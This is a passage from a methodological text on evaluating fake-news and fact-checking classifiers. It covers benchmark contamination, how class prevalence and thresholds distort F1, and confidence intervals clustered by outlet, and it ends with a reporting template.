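The remaining part replaced names in LIAR2, an updated version of LIAR. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3-70B, which fell from 41.0% to 31.2%, to a gain of 3.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. The overall score is

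(1 + change in accuracy) × (score on written stories + score on live claims) / 2.

The live score is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of answers that cite at least three sources. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall score, (1 − 0.012) × (0.718 + 0.878) / 2 = 0.788.

Xu and Yan then trained GPT-4o-mini on test material to see whether the overall score would hold steady. After the heaviest training on items with their labels, its score on the written stories rose from 0.40 to 0.52 and its live score from 0.62 to 0.85. Replacing names had raised its accuracy by 0.03 before this training but lowered it by 0.18 afterward. The overall score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, which Xu and Yan take as evidence that the framework resists contamination.

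The overall score was stable only because two large changes offset each other: the average of the first two parts rose by about a third, and the multiplier fell by about a fifth. A model that had memorised LIAR2 but none of the new material would be marked down for results on the new stories that did not depend on memorisation. The separate scores are more useful than the total because a sharp fall after names are replaced is a clear warning in itself.

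### When prior knowledge belongs in the test

Prior knowledge is a legitimate aid in a test if the model would also have it when deployed. Human moderators consider an outlet's record, and Verhoeven and colleagues note that systems for rating publishers do much the same. They add that this approach can fail when a publisher is unknown, ambiguous or changing. A platform whose news comes mostly from well-known outlets can reasonably use a model that recognises them. It should test that model on its usual mix of outlets and report results for new outlets separately.

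Old hoaxes also return, and a model that has memorized the original fact-check is useful to a platform when they do. The test set should therefore contain about the same share of recurring claims as the platform receives. Gemini 3.0 Flash was 74.6% accurate on claims flagged as answerable from older knowledge and 66.8% accurate on the others. A platform where half the claims were answerable this way might expect accuracy of about 71%, while one with no such claims would expect about 67%.

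A test is invalid if the model relies on knowledge that would not have existed on the day of the verdict. A model trained in 2026 may have learned how a story from November 2025 ended, but a newsroom judging a story the morning it appears can't know the outcome. Prior knowledge also invalidates claims about generalisation, because a high score on familiar outlets or resolved events can't show how a model will handle unfamiliar ones, even if that knowledge would be useful elsewhere.

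A newer model may beat an older one on last year's news only because its training data includes that year. A newsroom choosing between them can compare them most fairly on stories published after both models were released, giving each model the same saved evidence and recording its verdicts before the fact-checks appear.

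## Separating a real loss of accuracy from changes in class balance, threshold and sample

A classifier's score on new outlets, dates, events or topics can differ from its score on a random split for reasons other than a real loss of accuracy. The new test set may contain a different share of false items, the old threshold may not suit it, or a few unusual outlets may account for the gap.

### How F1 can fall while the classifier stays the same

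Suppose a classifier flags 90% of false items and 10% of true ones. Among 1,000 items, half of them false, it flags 450 false items and 50 true ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. If only 100 of the 1,000 items are false, it flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 true items. Recall is still 0.90, but precision is now 0.50 and

F1 = (2 × 90) / (2 × 90 + 90 + 10) = 0.64.

F1 fell by 26 points although the classifier's false positive and false negative rates did not change. The table extends the example to a platform where 1% of items are false.

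| Measure | 50% false | 10% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy holds steady here only because the classifier is equally good on both classes. In general,

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity,

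where specificity is the share of true items that the classifier leaves unflagged. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, worked through a case with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. As prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 while F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.02.

Recall, specificity, their average (balanced accuracy) and ROC AUC do not depend on the class mix, but each can be high when a classifier's verdicts are poor. A program that flags everything has perfect recall. Balanced accuracy is 0.90 in the last column of the table, even though 92% of the flagged items are true. ROC AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay high when the chosen threshold makes the verdicts useless. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports that ROC AUC also becomes erratic at very low prevalence.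 This is unsurprising when a test set has only a handful of false items.

MCC, which Verhoeven and colleagues used to compare years, depends on prevalence, though not much over the range found in many news datasets. A classifier that flags 50% of unreliable articles and 8% of reliable ones would have an MCC of 0.48 when 39% of articles are unreliable, as in their 2017 collection, and 0.47 when 25% are, which is typical of their later years. Its F1 would fall more, from 0.62 to 0.57. MCC was a sound choice for comparing those years, but it would not be a sound way to compare a balanced dataset with a platform where false items are rare.

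Average precision also changes with class balance. Baygin and colleagues took one set of scores and repeated each negative score 99 times, which lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing how well the scores separated the classes. ROC AUC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence, so a report should always give prevalence alongside average precision.

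A platform still needs to know its precision, because precision determines how many of its warnings are wrong. It can calculate this for its own prevalence from the two error rates:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares this formula with assuming that precision stays the same from one pool of data to another, using a detector unrelated to news. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two pools where most items were positive, but was 0.183 on a third where 10.5% were positive. The formula gave 0.177 for the third pool, using the recall measured there.

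### Four scores for one drop

Verma uses a procedure that separates most of these effects. The tester freezes the classifier and computes four kinds of score on the new test set, then on the random split.

1. **At the deployed threshold.** Compute F1 with the threshold that the developer chose before the test.
2. **At the best possible threshold.** Try every threshold on the new test set and keep the highest F1. The gain over the first score is the most that a better threshold could recover.
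3. **Without a threshold.** Compute ROC AUC and average precision from the classifier's raw scores.
4. **At matched prevalence.** Keep all P false items and draw P × (1 − π) / π true items at random, where π is the prevalence in the random split. Compute F1 at the deployed threshold, repeat the draw at least 20 times and average the results.

If the new test set has too many false items, the tester keeps all the true items and draws a sample of the false ones.

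The second score is an upper limit because the tester chooses the threshold using the test labels. To get a realistic figure, the tester can label a small sample of the new material, choose the threshold on that sample and apply it to the rest.

A threshold can stop working just because the class mix has changed. Suppose a classifier gives well-calibrated probabilities on data where half the items are false, so that 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are false. If only 10% of items are false in use, and nothing else has changed, the odds that an item with a given score is false should be nine times lower. An item with a score of 0.5 then has a 10% chance of being false, and an item needs a score of 0.9 to have a 50% chance.

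A platform may want a different threshold from the one with the highest F1. Baygin and colleagues compared five thresholds on the same scores, weighting a missed positive 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold chosen for F1 had an F1 of 0.74 and a weighted error of 474 per 1,000 cases, while a much lower threshold had an F1 of 0.52 and a weighted error of 274. F1 should therefore be expected to fall if a platform lowers its threshold because it would rather check too many stories than miss one.

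Weighting can replace the random draws in the fourth step. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) keeps every item and adjusts the counts as if the prevalence were π₀ instead of π, which for precision and F1 amounts to multiplying the false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

### The ISOT topic test

In Verma's topic split, the real training articles came from Reuters' politics section and the real test articles from its world news section. Fake articles made up 11.9% of the test set in this split, compared with 46.1% in the random split.

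| Score | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on validation articles | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| F1, deployed threshold | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1, best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| F1, matched prevalence | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
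| ROC AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points from the random split to the topic split, but by only 4.8 points at matched prevalence. Verma concludes that the changed class mix and an unsuitable threshold caused most of the fall. That is one fair reading, but the share assigned to each cause depends on the order in which one makes the changes. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged 0.6% of real articles in the random split and 5.5% in the topic split, while recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%. Combining each split's two rates with each of the two prevalences gives four values of F1.

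| Error rates from | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| New topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The lower prevalence of fake articles would have lowered the score by less than two points at the original error rates, but it lowered the score by nearly 14 once the classifier was flagging 5.5% of real articles. Most of the fall therefore comes from the two changes together, because a higher false-positive rate lowers the score far more when real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one. Anyone who reports a single percentage for the effect of class balance should state which change they made first.

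Weighting gives the same answer as resampling here. The classifier flagged about 531 real articles and 1,246 fake ones. Weighting the real articles by 0.158 reduces the 531 to 84, and F1 is then 0.943.

The loss of ranking ability is real, because ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence. Its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9872 means that the classifier ranked a random real article above a random fake one about once in 78 pairs, compared with once in 2,000 before. Verma wrongly describes the 5.2-point fall in average precision as unaffected by the change in prevalence too. Low prevalence has little effect on average precision when the ranking is nearly perfect, as in his split by date, where fake articles were about as rare but average precision barely fell. The effect is larger when the ranking is worse, so some of the 5.2 points would probably disappear if he also computed average precision on the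 matched samples.

The split by date also shows how a change in class balance can look like a loss from ageing. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.9774, but at matched prevalence it was 0.9914.

Even after matching, the two training sets differ in class balance. About 60% of the articles that Verma trained on for the topic test were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split, because most of the fake articles fell into the training topics. A classifier trained on a higher share of fake articles will tend to flag more borderline articles, so some of the extra false positives may come from class balance rather than unfamiliar topics. Giving both training sets the same mix would remove this uncertainty.

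DistilBERT lost much more. It flagged nearly every fake article and about 77% of the real ones, and its F1 of 0.26 was barely above the 0.21 from calling everything fake. The best threshold would have raised F1 to 0.80, so the model could still rank articles fairly well, and most of its failure came from its threshold. At matched prevalence it scored 0.69, but calling everything fake would score 0.63 there. Matching raises the baseline along with the score, so the tester should report both.

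The validation results showed no sign of this. The validation articles came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was slightly higher than in the random split. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds. Validation F1 averaged 0.9999 and test F1 averaged 0.26, and even the best run had a lower average precision on new topics than the linear classifier. A developer choosing between the two models by validation score would have picked DistilBERT.

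A validation set drawn from a third topic might have revealed the problem earlier. ISOT's subject field divides the real articles into only two sections, so a tester would have to group them by content to get a third topic.

### When the news gets easier to classify

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, asked language models to rate the plausibility of PolitiFact claims from June 2015 to August 2024. They split PolitiFact's six grades into fake and real at the usual cutoff. The yearly share of real claims averaged 51% in 2015–2019 and 38% in 2020–2024. The number of claims PolitiFact rated also fell, from 1,696 in 2016 to 388 in 2023.

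The change in class mix alone would raise F1. A classifier that flagged 70% of fake claims and 30% of real ones would have an F1 of 0.70 in the earlier period and 0.74 in the later one. The counts can't show whether politicians made more false claims or PolitiFact chose more of them to check.

ROC AUC, which does not depend on class balance, also rose, so class mix does not explain the whole trend. One fixed version of GPT-4o, without web search, scored 0.775 on claims from 2015–2018 and 0.815 on claims from 2021–2024. The rise continued after the models' training cut-offs, so memory of the fact-checks is an unlikely cause. On Snopes, however, scores fell from near-perfect on old claims to clearly lower after the cut-offs. The trend therefore depends on which claims a site publishes as well as the year.

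Chen and colleagues checked the PolitiFact result with RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less knowledge of the world. Its AUC was 0.680 when trained on claims from 2015 and tested on 2016, and 0.765 when trained on 2022 and tested on 2023–24, even though the later training set had about half as many claims. The trend also held when they removed the speaker or the date, or paraphrased the claims for the language models.

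They found that, among fake claims, the grade "false" became more common relative to "barely true", and claims with either grade became less plausible. Older fake claims often exaggerated something a reader would have to look up, while many recent ones are sensational enough to reject on common sense.

A change in the mix of grades within a class can change even measures that do not depend on prevalence, such as recall. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of "false" claims and 50% of "barely true" ones. If the two grades are equally common, its recall is 65%. If "false" claims outnumber "barely true" ones by four to one, its recall is 74%. Resampling the two classes would not correct this. The tester should report recall for each grade, and can average the grades with the same weights in every year. This would not correct for the change in plausibility within each grade.

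If a developer replaced a 2015 classifier with a 2022 one and AUC rose from 0.680 to 0.765, the rise could be due to easier claims rather than a better classifier. Running both classifiers on the same recent claims, as in a temporal test, would show whether the claims had become easier.

### Ten outlets are ten observations

A drop in accuracy measured on a few outlets or events may not appear again with others. Ten thousand articles from ten outlets can give a precise score for those outlets but only a rough estimate for any other. Baygin and colleagues constructed a comparable case with 700 measurements from ten people. Treating the measurements as independent gave an accuracy of 0.857, with a 95% interval from 0.829 to 0.881. Treating the people as the independent units widened the interval to between 0.677 and 0.916. Three people with many measurements had also raised the overall accuracy,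 and the average accuracy per person was only 0.691.

A standard formula gives the number of independent articles that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of articles, m is the number per outlet, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's success on two articles from the same outlet. With ten outlets, 100 articles each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 articles give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 48 independent ones. Collecting 1,000 articles from each outlet would raise that number only to about 50.

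The loss of precision is large in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. He recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. For a veracity classifier, these are the number of outlets or events and the number of articles.

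The tester can resample whole outlets to get an interval:

1. Save the classifier's score and the correct label for every test article.
2. Draw as many outlets as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw reliable and unreliable outlets separately so that both classes always appear.
3. Take all the articles of each outlet drawn and compute the score.
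4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

The same method works for events, but it becomes unreliable when there are few of them. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with 12 groups and 92% with 15. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) also warns of problems when one or two groups differ greatly from the rest, as Ferguson does in PHEME. A narrow interval from five groups may only mean that those five happened to be alike.

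With nine events or ten outlets, a simpler interval is often better. The tester computes the score for each outlet and uses

mean ± t × s / √G,

where s is the standard deviation across the G outlets and t comes from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. If ten outlets average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 12 points, t is 2.26 and the interval runs from about 71% to 89%. This assumes that the outlets resemble a random sample of those the classifier will meet, which is seldom quite true.

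Comparing two classifiers takes fewer outlets if both classify the same articles. An outlet that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the tester should calculate the difference in accuracy within each outlet before averaging. If one classifier leads by two points on average and the lead has a standard deviation of two points across ten outlets, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0.6 to 3.4 points, even though separate intervals for the two classifiers could overlap almost completely.

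### Repeated splits and the worst group

Repeating a source-disjoint split with new draws shows how much the score depends on which outlets are used for training and which for testing. The range can be very wide, as it was in the 2019 study that left out ten outlets at a time. But every draw reuses the same pool of outlets, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that repetition adds no new independent units. Dividing the standard deviation of 50 draws by √50 would therefore give a standard error that is far too small. The tester should report the spread of scores across the draws and the number of outlets in the pool.

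Resampling saved predictions leaves out the variation that comes from training on different outlets, which repeated splits include. Random seeds add further variation. DistilBERT's average precision on new topics had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across Verma's five seeds, with the same articles each time.

A classifier's average score can stay high even if it fails entirely on one group of articles. Satire is so rare in misinfo-general that misclassifying every satirical article would lower overall accuracy by less than two points. A tester should report the score on the worst group as well as the average, whether the groups are outlets, events or political leanings.

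However, the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on each of ten outlets and the tester has 50 articles from each. The lowest score will be about 71% on average, even though the classifier is equally accurate on all ten outlets. To guard against this, the tester can choose the groups before looking at the results, report each group's size and confidence interval, and check the worst group again on fresh articles. If all the articles in a group share a label, its accuracy is either recall or specificity, so the tester should compare it with other groups in the same class.

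### A template for reporting results

The four counts are the most useful entry, because a reader can use them to recalculate precision and F1 for any prevalence.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Test | What is new to the classifier, and what overlaps with training |
| Labels | Claim, article or source; the rater and date; which class counts as positive |
| Selection | Who chose the items, and the mix of grades or topics in each period |
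| Size | Items, outlets and events in each class |
| Prevalence | In training, in both test sets and, if known, in use |
| Threshold | Its value, the rule for choosing it and the data used |
| Counts | True and false positives and negatives, for both test sets |
| Scores | F1 at the deployed threshold, the best threshold and matched prevalence; ROC AUC; average precision |
| Baselines | The same scores for always answering "false" and always answering "true" |
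| Uncertainty | The interval, the unit resampled and the number of units; the spread over splits and seeds |
| Groups | The mean over groups, and the worst group with its size and interval |
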